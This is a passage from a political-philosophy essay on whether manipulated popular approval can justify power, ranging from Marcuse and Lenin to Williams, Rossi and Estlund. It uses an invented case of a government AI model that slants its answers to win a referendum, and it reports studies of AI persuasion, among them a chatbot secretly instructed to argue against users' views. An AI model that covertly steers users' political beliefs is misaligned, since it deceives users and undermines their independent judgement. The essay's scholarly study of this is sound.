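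Marcuse's essay "Repressive Tolerance" (1965) came closer to setting up a tribunal. He argued that where a few people control the media, tolerating all opinions equally favours the existing order, because audiences have already made up their minds when they hear dissenters. He proposed tolerating movements of the left and withdrawing tolerance from those of the right. The groups that would lose freedom of speech and assembly included those that promoted aggressive policies or racial discrimination and those that opposed extending social security and medical care. He thought that anyone who had learned to think rationally and autonomously was qualified to decide what should be tolerated, and in a 1968 postscript he denied that he wanted an elite to rule. Yet millions of voters oppose higher welfare spending, and under his proposal someone would have to forbid them to hold meetings about it.

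In a 1970 book on Marcuse, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre asked how Marcuse had acquired the right to say what other people's true needs are, and how he had escaped the indoctrination he thought affected everybody else. If indoctrination reaches as deep as Marcuse claimed, it probably reached him too. If he could think his way out, so can other people, and they do not need him to decide for them. MacIntyre added that nobody can liberate people from above, because treating them as material for others to free makes them more passive.

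Marcuse can partly explain how he escaped the manipulation he describes. People do not all fall for the same things, and someone who has left a sect may understand it better than its members do. But explaining how he came to know better would not show that he is entitled to decide for others. A former sect member can warn those who remain, and may be right in everything she says, without gaining any authority over them.

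### Real interests without a vanguard

In *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique*, Pablo Gilabert tries to keep the idea of real interests without using it to justify ruling over others. He defines a person's interests as whatever contributes to her well-being, meaning how well her life goes for her. Subjectivists about well-being hold that things benefit us only because we want them or because they help us get what we want. Gilabert is an objectivist, who thinks that some things, such as friendship or developing one's talents, can be good for people who do not want them. We sometimes come to want something new and conclude that it would have been good for us all along, which is hard to explain if wanting it is what makes it good.

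Gilabert applies this standard to work. Workers have real interests in having a say over what they do, using their abilities and cooperating with others, and many jobs frustrate all of these. People may accept such jobs partly because they believe that anyone who works hard will get ahead, or that people are too selfish for a fairer economy. Critics can call these beliefs false and the jobs bad for the people who do them. Unlike Lukács, Gilabert does not tie the standard to a class's place in history, so a worker can dispute it by pointing to what makes her own life go well.

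Gilabert also rejects what he calls the elitist thesis, that people are thoroughly captive to ideology and cannot identify their own interests. He points to the unions and labour laws that workers have won. Like Heath, he thinks those who stay quiet may be acting sensibly.

Objective standards can still sound authoritarian, and Gilabert responds to this charge. He argues that a criticism can be true even if the critic isn't justified in believing it, puts it disrespectfully and moves no one. He also gives three reasons to value self-determination: people have a moral right to set the terms on which they live, they often know best what benefits them, and running their own lives is part of their well-being. He therefore thinks it would be right to give workers real alternatives to stunting jobs, but wrong to force them to take those alternatives. In his view, philosophers should offer their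 conclusions as hypotheses for everyone to discuss.

This is a good answer, but it relies mostly on Gilabert's principle that what is right limits what we may do in pursuit of what is good. Without that principle, a person could accept his whole list of goods, rank self-determination low on it, and override people for the sake of the rest. The principle would protect people just as well under a subjectivist theory. Gilabert also allows that critics may have to act in more "conflictive and strategic" ways towards powerful oppressors who refuse to deliberate, though they should aim to bring these oppressors into discussion eventually. Lenin described his opponents in exactly these terms, so much depends on who decides that the exception applies.

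### From "they would want it" to "we may impose it"

Without its Marxism, the vanguard's argument is that people would want a policy if nobody had deceived them, so the vanguard may impose it now. Even if the claim about what people would want is true, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose a woman knows that her brother would leave his job if he learned what his employer was doing. She may tell him, and perhaps she should, but she may not send in his resignation.

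The missing premise is that anyone who knows what people would want if they weren't deceived may act on it without their agreement. A narrow version is reasonable. Surgeons operate on unconscious patients who would presumably consent, and a passer-by may pull a stranger back from a bridge that is about to collapse. In these cases there is no chance to ask, and the person can soon make their own decisions again. Russian voters, however, could speak for themselves, since Lenin's government had let them vote and could have asked them again.

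The premise would also give too many people authority to act. Lenin, Luxemburg, the Mensheviks and the SRs all had conflicting theories of what working people really needed. If sincere belief in one's theory is enough, each of them would have been justified in closing the Assembly. If the theory must also be correct, somebody has to choose who judges that, which is the problem Dahl raised about guardians.

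Even if the vanguard is right about what people would want, that may not justify acting without their consent. Undeceived peasants might have wanted both the land decree and the power to dismiss the government that issued it. Correcting people's false beliefs does not remove their wish to be asked. Gilabert discusses a test from Raymond Geuss on which people's real interests are those they would form in conditions of freedom, with correct information and without coercion or deprivation. A critic can use this test to show that present conditions are bad and to call for better ones. If people are being deceived, better conditions would include a free press and rivals who can answer the government. The test does not support a policy that people have still not accepted.

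### Thanks afterwards

Lenin's remaining defence is that people would come to agree. We sometimes give weight to later thanks. If a patient who resisted an operation is glad of it a year later, that is some evidence that the surgeon was right, because the surgery cured his leg without changing his judgement. If it had changed his judgement, his gratitude would be very weak evidence.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose we start out thinking a policy is as likely to serve people as not. In a free country, the chance that a majority will endorse it ten years later might be 80% if it serves them and 20% if it doesn't. An endorsement would then raise our confidence that the policy serves people from 50% to 80%. Now suppose the people who imposed the policy also run the schools and have closed the opposition's newspapers. The chance of a majority endorsement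 might be 95% if the policy serves people and 90% if it doesn't. An endorsement is now more likely, but it would raise our confidence only from 50% to about 51%.

The vanguard cannot easily object to this reasoning, since it used the same reasoning to dismiss the earlier vote. Lenin set aside majorities formed under capitalism because the ruling class controlled what people heard. His party's own majorities deserved the same suspicion once the party controlled what people heard.

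He could reply that he was counting on experience, and that no propaganda can persuade a peasant that he has land when he has none. That is true, and it makes some later approval worth listening to. But people can use experience to correct a government only if they can act on what they learn. In the winter and spring of 1918, elections to local soviets, the bodies Lenin had called a higher form of democracy than the Assembly, often produced majorities against the Bolsheviks. The government rejected many of these results and dissolved the soviets concerned. A Bolshevik leader in Tula reported to the party's Central Committee that the workers' mood had changed quickly after the soviet took power. He wrote that his party had been "forced to block new elections to the soviet" and had refused to recognise some that went against it.

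A promise of later endorsement would be more credible if the vanguard named a date, let its rivals campaign freely until then, and agreed to give up power if the people said no. The vanguard would then face much the same new election that Luxemburg had asked for.

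## Discounting approval without giving anyone the right to override it

Lenin made two claims about the majority that voted against his party: the ruling class had shaped what these voters heard, and his party could therefore rule without them. One can accept the first claim and reject the second. On this view, approval that a ruler has manufactured does not help to justify the ruler's power, but discovering the manipulation gives nobody else the right to rule.

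### What Williams's principle tests

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument for discounting such approval. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, Williams (2005) starts from what he calls the first political question, which is how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. A state that keeps order by terrorising people has become part of the problem, so Williams thinks a state must offer each of its subjects a justification of its power that goes beyond its ability to force them. He calls this the basic legitimation demand. The Spartans offered no such justification to the Helots, whom they held as slaves, and in at least one period Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on them when they took office. Williams sees the Helots as enemies rather than subjects, and their revolts as simply attempts to fight back. Some critics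 think the demand tacitly relies on moral claims that Williams said he could do without. Hall (2015) rejects this charge in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*.

Suppose the Spartans had instead taught Helot children that Spartans deserve to rule, and the children grew up believing it. The Helots would then accept the justification for Spartan rule, but only because the Spartans had used force to supply the teachers. Williams writes that people can be "drilled by coercive power itself into accepting its exercise". Under his critical theory principle, acceptance produced this way doesn't count in that power's favour.

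In an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams imagined how people might apply the principle to themselves. The disadvantaged members of a society believe that it distributes power and advantages justly, but they realise that they believe this only because instructors from the more powerful party trained them to. They then see that the instructors get their authority from the system, and so are qualified to vouch for it only if it is just. They also notice that the instructors would probably teach the same thing if it were false, because the instructors benefit from the belief and learned it in the same way. The disadvantaged then have no reason to go on believing it. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, reads this as a test for circular reasoning, in which people can trust their rulers' claims only by assuming that their rulers are trustworthy.

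Schools also use power to teach geometry, but Williams thinks pupils can usually trust what they are taught. Their teachers have no obvious motive to teach false theorems, and the lessons give pupils at least a rough idea of how to discover such truths themselves.

Unlike Lukács, someone who applies this test does not need to know people's true interests. She asks only how people came to accept a power and whether they have any other reason to accept it. Both she and the people themselves can ask this without a theory of justice.

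But Williams goes further than discounting approval. He thinks that once the instructors' authority has collapsed, the disadvantaged have reason to reject the system, which now looks like bare power. He is also willing to say that the system was already unjust when everybody accepted it. In his story, though, the disadvantaged reach this verdict for themselves. An observer who reaches it before them has only a hypothesis about why the disadvantaged believe what they do.

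### Who confirms the diagnosis

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968), compared the critic of ideology to a psychoanalyst. An analyst may suspect that a patient fears his employer because he once feared his father, but only the patient can confirm this, by recognising his own history in it. In *Theory and Practice*, Habermas added that people who set out to enlighten others cannot stand permanently above them, because everybody in the process is a participant.

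Raymond Geuss (1981), in *The Idea of a Critical Theory*, turned this into a general condition. If a critic tells people that they hold a belief only because they have never been able to discuss it freely, the diagnosis is confirmed only if they would accept it and drop the belief once they could discuss it freely. Aytac reports that Geuss asks whether a belief is "reflectively unacceptable" to those who hold it, not whether it violates an outside moral standard.

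Habermas described free conditions as an ideal speech situation, in which anyone may speak, anyone may question any claim, and nobody's rank or threats affect the result. No real discussion fully meets this standard, so a critic can always say that people's approval was not free. Suppose a critic tells some factory workers that they think their pay is fair only because they read nothing but the company newsletter. The workers then spend a year reading other newspapers and meeting without their managers, and they still think the pay is fair. If the critic replies that they are not free yet, and would say so every year, then the requirement of free conditions no longer limits her power to dismiss their view. She should therefore say in advance which obstacles she thinks sustain the belief, and give up the diagnosis if the belief survives their removal.

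If the critic runs the meetings, picks the speakers and finds jobs for people who come to agree with her, her own power may have produced the acceptance that seems to confirm her criticism, so Williams's principle applies to her too.

Williams did not share Habermas's hope that discussion free of domination would bring out the truth about justice. But we do not need that hope to discount an approval. We only need to find out whether people endorse the approval on reflection.

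### When a hierarchy certifies itself

In *Ideology Critique without Morality* (2023), the political theorists Ugur Aytac and Enzo Rossi make a narrower complaint than the charge of false consciousness, which implies that people's beliefs are false. They imagine a patriarchal society in which people believe that father has everyone's best interests at heart. The belief may be true, but if people hold it because fathers have drilled it into them, then fathers have been judges in their own case. Likewise, a journal editor should not rely on a scholar's review of her own manuscript, even if nobody knows the work better.

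They argue that people tend to accept evidence that suits their own group, which psychologists call politically motivated reasoning. This is equally true of people at the bottom and the top of a hierarchy, but only those at the top can spread their beliefs through the whole society and shield them from challenge. A belief therefore does not count as support for a hierarchy if it is common because of the hierarchy's power and also helps keep that hierarchy in place.

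Aytac and Rossi apply this to countries in the Middle East and North Africa whose governments send girls to school and employ women, but keep family laws that leave both under the control of male relatives. Rulers there often present themselves as fathers of the nation. One study of speeches by the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, found that he portrayed protesters as unruly women and youngsters who did not know their place. These states help keep patriarchal values alive, and their leaders appeal to the same values to justify their authority.

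The complaint gives people a pro tanto reason to withdraw their support, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. One person may believe in absolute monarchy because her school drilled it into her, and another because she has read Hobbes's *Leviathan* and found it convincing. The complaint applies only to the first person's support. Aytac and Rossi call their approach "normative but not prescriptive" because they evaluate a justification without telling anyone what to do about it.

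Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, uses the same complaint as a filter on preferences. Political scientists often judge a democracy by how closely its policies match public opinion. A close match doesn't show that people have reason to support their rulers, because the rulers may have instilled the opinions. Rossi would first remove the beliefs that self-certifying power produced and then look at the support that remains. This filter can remove preferences but not add ones that people ought to have had. He suggests that the people subject to a power should then decide whether it is justified, since they are best placed to understand what it does. Criticism of ideology can help them keep their "cognitive windscreen reasonably clean". He offers leaving the decision to them as a question for further research rather than a firm thesis.

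Rossi also reports an objection from Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene, who side with Max Weber. They think a ruler can shape his subjects' values and still rule legitimately, so long as he governs in line with those values and his subjects can see that he does. In their view, Williams can forbid this only by bringing in morality or by building the ban into his definition of politics. Rossi replies that the problem is about knowledge. If a state has distorted what people know about their society, they cannot tell whether it is governing them or waging a successful war on some of them. South Africa's apartheid government, for example, defended its rule with stories about ethnic origins that historical evidence easily refutes.

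This reply works better for facts than for values. If a state teaches children to prize obedience, they may grow up to describe their society accurately and still prize obedience. Their support would be suspect under Rossi's filter, but it is harder to say what they have got wrong.

Aytac and Rossi accept that their test might discredit the beliefs behind many states, companies and families, and they regard this as a strength. But it is a drawback for anyone who has to decide which votes to count, because a test that almost every approval fails cannot distinguish a rigged referendum from an ordinary one. The test is more useful for comparing results, since a critic can ask how much more the power in question influenced one result than it usually influences results.

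The test also applies to those who want to overthrow a hierarchy. Aytac and Rossi warn that elites can capture progressive movements too. If a revolutionary party teaches workers that only the party understands them, the workers' agreement is not independent evidence for that claim.

### The no-transfer argument

A defender of the vanguard can accept all of this and still ask who will act for the people if their approval is worthless. There is an argument against giving that role to the person who saw through the manipulation, even though she may seem the natural choice.

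1. A ruler who cites popular approval claims that it helps to give him a right to rule.
2. Approval can do this only if people gave it by using their own judgement, and not if the ruler's power produced it.
3. A critic shows that the ruler's power produced this approval.
4. So this approval does not help to give the ruler a right to rule.
5. A right to rule needs grounds of its own. Nobody acquires it merely because a rival lacks it, or by discovering that a rival lacks it.
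6. So the critic's discovery gives her no right to rule the people or to decide for them.

People who would take every vote at face value reject the second premise, but they then have to give rulers credit for approval won by silencing everyone else. The third premise is a matter of evidence. The vanguard has to reject the fifth, which we take for granted in other cases. If a handwriting expert proves that a nurse forged a dying man's will to leave herself his house, the house goes to the man's heirs, not to the expert.

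In *Democratic Authority*, the American philosopher David Estlund (2008) defends a similar point about knowledge. He grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and his reply to it is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his view, people can have authority over others only on grounds that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are.

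An engineer who exposes the assistant's slant has an even weaker claim than Estlund's expert, because she may know nothing about terrorism or policing.

Estlund thinks people can sometimes have authority over others who have not agreed to it. After a plane crash, a flight attendant may order passengers to help the injured, because it would be wrong of them to refuse. The no-transfer argument is compatible with this, since it shows only that a discovery is not enough by itself to give someone authority. A critic may also hold an office that gives her some authority. A constitutional court can annul a vote, as Romania's did with a presidential election in 2024, but the constitution, not the judges' discovery of the problem, gives them that power and sets its limits.

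Some philosophers think that whoever would govern best has a right to govern. They can reject the fifth premise, but on their view popular approval never helps give anyone a right to rule, so it doesn't matter whether anyone manipulated it. A vanguard that takes this view has given up its complaint about manipulation and is claiming only to be better at governing.

Enoch holds that choices that are not fully autonomous lose their usual protection against interference, and this view is harder to answer. If it is right, people whom a ruler has manipulated have a weaker complaint when somebody interferes with them. But noticing the manipulation does not give a critic the right to interfere. A critic who relies on Enoch's view still needs some further ground for being the one who does so.

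### Asking people about their own preferences

Feminist philosophers face the same problem when they write about women who seem content with very little. In her essay "Minds of Their Own" (2002), Uma Narayan criticised two common pictures of women in other cultures who follow patriarchal customs: the prisoner, on whom others force the custom, and the dupe, who embraces it completely. Narayan discussed women from a Sufi Muslim community in Delhi who wore the veil and lived in seclusion. They complained about the discomfort and the schooling they had missed, but they also valued the respect that veiling brought them and knew what they would lose if they stopped.

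Narayan thinks these women were bargaining, since they could not have the respect without the veil. She treats their decisions as real choices made under constraints, and would rather governments widen women's options than forbid what they have chosen. Aytac and Rossi likewise allow that subordinate people sometimes have strategic reasons for passing on the beliefs that keep them down.

Serene Khader (2011), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, gives outsiders more grounds for suspicion. She thinks a preference is suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in bad conditions, and would probably change if the person thought it over in better ones. Unlike Williams, Khader relies on a view of what is good for people. But she thinks such suspicion should lead development workers to talk to the women concerned, not decide for them.

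Suppose an aid worker visits a village where the women eat last and say they need less food than men. She may suspect that they have adjusted their wants to what they can get. When she asks, one woman says she really does believe she needs less and would like to see what a nurse has to say. Another says she is as hungry as anyone, but her sons will have to support her when she is old and she can't risk angering them. The aid worker could not have learned from looking at what they ate that the first woman might want information and the second a pension.

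In conversations like these, the women may tell the aid worker what they think she wants to hear if she controls the village's grant. She also cannot talk to a whole electorate. A secret ballot solves both problems, but it doesn't let voters explain themselves, so interviews are a useful supplement when a vote's meaning is disputed.

### The 55% vote

The referendum on emergency powers is a harder case for Williams's principle than the drilled Helots, because Williams wrote about coercive power and the government forced nobody to use its assistant. Rossi extends the principle to political power that does not coerce. That seems right here, since ministers used state resources to win approval for expanding their own powers.

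Even so, the principle covers only some of what the assistant told people. It applies when the assistant explained how well the emergency powers had worked, because the government was then judging its own performance, even if every figure was accurate. It does not apply when the assistant explained a tax form, because the government was no more vouching for its own authority than a mathematics teacher is when she explains Pythagoras's theorem.

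Williams's test discounts a person's acceptance only if the power in question is the *sole* reason for it. A voter who relied on the assistant but also lived through a bombing has another reason, which the designers did not give her. A critic therefore can't discount the whole 55% and has to estimate how many votes depended on the slant.

Suppose researchers show some volunteers the original answers and others a balanced version, and the balanced version lowers support by two points. A majority of 53% would have approved anyway, so the approval stands, although the government behaved badly and may deserve punishment. Now suppose the drop is six points, with a margin of error of three points. Support without the slant would then lie between 46% and 52%, and nobody can say whether there was a real majority. In that case the result cannot justify the extension, but it would be just as wrong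 to announce that the public rejected it.

The critic can use Habermas's and Geuss's condition to check her diagnosis. The government publishes the designers' records, the assistant gives both sides' arguments for a few months, and people vote again. If 55% approve again, she was wrong about this majority. She may think they have made a terrible decision, and she can keep arguing with them. But if she still wants to discount their approval, she has to point to something else the government did, not to their disagreement with her.

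### Loyalty that power has created

Aytac thinks Williams's test condemns too much. He imagines a ruler who discriminates against one group, the outsiders. The discrimination gives everyone else, the insiders, a strong sense of belonging together, and they accept the ruler because he is one of them. Psychologists have found that people favour their own group even when the division between groups is trivial, so a state can easily create such loyalties. Because the ruler's power produced the insiders' acceptance, that acceptance fails Williams's test.

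But Aytac argues that the ruler has not dominated the insiders. He compares them to a woman who feels safer after a police officer arrests an attacker, and becomes careless. The officer's power has influenced her and even given her a mistaken belief, but the officer coerced only the attacker. Since Williams wanted his test to detect subtle coercion, Aytac would add a condition. We should discount people's acceptance only if a power is the sole cause of it *and* the ruler exercised that power, directly or indirectly, over them. Censorship still counts as power over readers, because it deprives them of information that their rulers keep.

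If the insiders' acceptance counts, the ruler seems to benefit from persecuting the outsiders. Aytac answers that such a state may be legitimate for the insiders while the outsiders remain subordinated. This is uncomfortable, but critics can still fault the ruler without overriding the insiders' approval. Williams requires a state to justify itself to *each* subject, and a state that persecutes the outsiders has failed to do so, however warmly the insiders approve.

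Aytac's version is also safer because it gives critics less room to dismiss elections. People often vote out of loyalty to a group, and past governments have shaped many of those groups. A critic who could discount every loyalty that power had helped to create could discount almost any election. Aytac's version still covers referendum voters who relied only on the assistant, because its designers knew what it had left out and its users did not.

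### Running the counterfactual

Williams saw that it was difficult to decide what his own principle should count as "produced by" coercive power. The political philosopher Glen Newey thought that nobody could resolve this difficulty. As Favara (2019) explains in *Glen Newey's Critique of Legitimacy*, the test requires us to imagine a situation without the effects of power and ask whether people would still accept the regime. But there are many such situations, and no fact settles which is the right one. The extension might win 51% if the assistant had been balanced, 48% if it had never existed, and 44% if ministers had not campaigned either, so whoever chooses the comparison can decide whether the extension counts as having majority support.

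Newey also described what he called power loops. A government uses its power when it tries to justify itself, and this changes what people find acceptable. Its attempt to settle whether it is legitimate therefore raises the question again. Mosher (2019), in *Glen Newey's Brief Against Comprehensive Justification*, likens this to scientific training, which prepares students to solve problems within a theory but not to doubt it. Mosher suspects that there is no way out of these loops, and cites Montesquieu's view that a republic of equals needs the full power of education to teach citizens to love equality. If we discounted all acceptance produced by teaching, we would have to discount most people's acceptance of democracy.

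These are good objections to anyone who wants to know what people would think in a world without power, but the referendum's critics don't need to know that. They object to the choice of an answer for its effect on support, so the relevant comparison is the same campaign without that choice. In that campaign, support is 51% and the extension passes. The other two figures come from different comparisons, and a critic who prefers them has to explain what was wrong with having an assistant at all, or with ministers campaigning.

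A second vote is better still, because it replaces an imagined choice with an actual one. Somebody has to set its terms, and Newey would point out that this too is an exercise of power. But citizens can challenge those terms, and the next vote will be held under different ones. This circularity is much less dangerous when people can vote again than when a ruler has prevented them from doing so.

Somebody also has to decide whether the first vote was defective, and this person may look like one of Dahl's guardians, but her powers can be much narrower. An auditor who rejects a company's accounts can make it prepare new ones, but does not take over its finances. An official who examines a referendum could likewise be allowed to order a new vote but not to decide the question herself. She might keep ordering new votes until she gets the result she wants. To prevent this, Parliament could limit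 the number of reruns and require her to publish her test before the count, so that she has to apply the same test whether or not she likes the result.

Favara finds a further danger in Newey's remarks. Theorists of legitimacy live under some power themselves, and when they declare some politics illegitimate, they can give a government an excuse to use force against dissenters. This is a reason to attach as little power as possible to the verdict, as the no-transfer argument does. If "illegitimate" means only that a certain vote does not support a certain policy, the word gives nobody an excuse to arrest the voters.

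### Who rules in the meantime

A country still has to be governed while its citizens reconsider their views. Rossi, in *On Glen Newey's Prescient Political Realism*, quotes Newey's view that the basic question of politics is "What do we do?" Newey thought that people who find every state's justification tainted end up as anarchists, who have no answer to that question. He also warned that attempts to free people from beliefs they acquired in dubious ways have "familiar perverse effects".

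Rossi replies that anarchists can have an answer. For more than nine-tenths of human history, people lived without states and enforced order on one another, so someone can reject the state without rejecting politics. This may be true, but it does not help a police officer decide, the morning after the referendum, whether she may still detain a suspect under the emergency powers.

Doing nothing before the new vote also favors one side. If the powers continue until then, ministers keep what they obtained by manipulation and have a motive to delay the vote. If the powers lapse, their opponents get what they wanted without winning a vote, which gives them a motive to allege manipulation as often as they can.

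Williams thinks legitimacy comes in degrees, and that keeping order is necessary for it though not always sufficient. A government can therefore have some claim to carry on for a while even when people have good reason to doubt its support. How much it may do depends on what the doubtful approval was for. The ministers in the invented case won office at an earlier election, which the assistant's answers about the referendum do not affect, so they can keep collecting taxes and running hospitals. Only the extension depended on the referendum, so the emergency powers should end on the date already in the law. If there is a serious threat, parliament could renew them for three months by an ordinary vote, for which its members would be accountable. The new referendum needs a date that neither side can move.

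Finding someone to run a new vote is much harder when the doubtful vote chose the government itself, because nobody has a recent and undisputed claim to office. In Russia, the Bolsheviks themselves would have organised the new elections that Luxemburg wanted. An outgoing president who stays on as caretaker may be a friend of one of the candidates, and a cabinet drawn from all the parties may be unable to agree on anything. A constitution can reduce the unfairness by naming the caretaker and limiting the caretaker's powers before anyone knows whom this will help. Without such a rule, a country has to choose its caretaker during the dispute.

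## How much approval is really produced by manipulation

A rule for rerunning votes matters only if manipulation can produce a majority that would not otherwise exist. Several decades of research mostly suggest that people are harder to sway than critics of a popular ruler suppose, at least where rival sources compete for their attention. These critics often assume that manipulation can produce such a majority because they think most people are easy to fool.

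### Why other people seem easy to fool

In 1945 the Opinion Research Corporation asked Americans whether the mass killing of Jews in Europe had changed their attitudes towards Jews in the United States. Nearly four in five said it had not, but more than half expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse. In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, Davison (1983) used this example and several small experiments to argue that people expect a persuasive message to affect others more than themselves. He thought this tendency might help explain why people fear heretical propaganda.

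*Understanding the third-person perception* (Sun, Pan and Shen, 2008) pooled 372 comparisons from 106 studies and concluded that the effect was robust. Its size depends on the message. *The first-person effect* (Moser, Paul and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the advertisements in that collection. For commercial and political ads, which people would rather not admit to being swayed by, respondents rated the influence on others 0.83 standard deviations higher than the influence on themselves, a large gap. For ads promoting good causes, the gap reversed (−0.47, though from only seven comparisons), and people claimed to be *more* responsive than others. Respondents were probably flattering themselves in both cases. A critic who calls a message propaganda is placing it in the group with the widest gap.

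This does not prove that critics overrate the public's gullibility. People cannot all be less easily influenced than everyone else, but Davison himself asked whether we overestimate effects on others or underestimate effects on ourselves. If the second is true, manipulation is more common than people think, and critics should count themselves among its possible victims.

People on either political side can have the impression that others are the ones being misled. In *"Fake News" Is What Happens to Others*, Kazun concluded from 119 interviews in Russia in spring 2024 that people see disinformation mainly as a threat to somebody else. Television viewers and internet users each thought the other group was more likely to fall victim to it. In the invented case, supporters of the extension could say the same things about the opposition's newspapers that the opposition says about the assistant.

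In *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, Altay and Acerbi (2023) tested whether this impression feeds the fear of misinformation. They surveyed about 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States, and compared five possible sources of worry, including dislike of new technology and a belief that the world is dangerous. The third-person gap, which is how much more vulnerable people think others are than themselves, predicted worry best, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.30. Low confidence in "people in general" mattered most, while confidence in friends and family made little difference. Across their surveys, 77% of respondents thought people in general were more vulnerable than they were, and 18% thought the reverse.

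These correlations are modest, with all five factors together explaining only about a tenth of the variation in worry. Altay and Acerbi also accept that some people are right to think they are less vulnerable than others. Their result is still a reason to ask a critic for evidence about voters she has never met, because those are the voters she is most likely to misjudge.

A low opinion of other people's judgement can also affect how someone is willing to treat them. In *Behind the third-person effect*, McLeod, Detenber and Eveland (2001) found that paternalistic attitudes were the strongest predictor of support for censorship they measured. The third-person gap itself seems to matter less, since Altay and Acerbi cite a meta-analysis that found its link with support for censorship to be small at best.

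### Mercier's case that people are hard to fool

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has argued for years that the gullible public is largely a myth. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) traces the belief that the public is gullible from ancient Greece through Marxism to some modern social psychology. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, he says that opponents of democracy used this belief as a reason to ignore popular opinion. Left-wing writers later used it to explain why oppressed people did not rebel.

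Mercier bases his own view on evolution. If listening to others had on average harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening, as animals that live in caves can lose their sight. Humans instead rely on what others tell them far more than chimpanzees do. Mercier argues that they can do so safely because they check whether a claim is plausible and whether its source is competent and means well. He calls these checks "open vigilance". He accepts that they evolved for a world without mass media, but he thinks they mostly lead people today to reject too much. For example, someone who refuses a vaccine has usually heard the accurate account and not believed it.

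The evolutionary argument shows only that listening is beneficial on average, so there can still be harmful exceptions. More direct evidence comes from the meta-analysis *Spotting False News and Doubting True News, A Meta-Analysis of News Judgments*, which combines experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a very large difference, and they were better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones.

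However, those participants were judging separate items that fact-checkers could sort into true and false. The assistant's 90% figure about detainees was true, so it would have passed any such check. A person can be good at spotting lies and still have no way of knowing that a source tested two true figures and kept the one that raised approval.

Mercier and his critics also disagree about the effects of holding false beliefs. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, dispute the claim that misinformation is not a significant problem. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, reply that distrust and polarisation make people receptive to false claims and also cause the behaviour that others blame on those claims. A parent who distrusts doctors may believe vaccines cause autism, but would have refused the vaccine anyway. Tay, van der Linden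 and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, answer that the influence runs both ways, and that we should also count misinformation's indirect effects.

The same disagreement could arise over the referendum. Citizens may have believed the assistant because they already trusted the government, in which case they would probably have voted for the extension without it. Or the assistant may have built up that trust. A survey showing that its users were more likely to vote yes would fit both explanations. Researchers can distinguish between them only by choosing at random who receives the persuasion.

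### From campaign leaflets to chatbots

Political scientists had run many experiments on campaign persuasion before chatbots existed. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on visits, phone calls and mail in American general elections, and their best estimate of the effect on how people voted was zero. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on campaign advertisements and found that an ad changed a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. But most voters in these elections could rely on a party label, and both sides were campaigning.

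Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer a voter's particular doubt. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved agreement by almost 12 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. In the one experiment with a follow-up, about two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

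Telling the model about the participant never added as much as one point, although much public worry concerns messages tailored to each person's psychology. Telling it to use facts and evidence worked best, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But accuracy suffered. Fact-checking showed that 81% of all claims were accurate, but for the March version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when the model was told to concentrate on facts.

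*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. The AI systems were 5.6 points more persuasive than people who had come through a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 5.9 points more persuasive than professional canvassers. They also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, they were still 4.1 points behind.

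The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to about the length and speed of a debater's replies. Normally it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

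When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had disappeared after four and a half months. If a referendum takes place half a year after people last discussed it with a chatbot, most of the chatbot's influence will probably have worn off.

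### What happens when nobody asks to be persuaded

Researchers paid the participants in these experiments to discuss politics with an AI. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon doubts that people would have such discussions in ordinary life, where attention is scarce and people readily discount sources they distrust. He expects AI to have only a limited effect on elections and worries more that careless use of it will erode trust in institutions.

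Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this doubt in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks. One group used an ordinary version. Another used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The third group used the ordinary version and had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

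The eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7), while the one open conversation changed it by 21 points.

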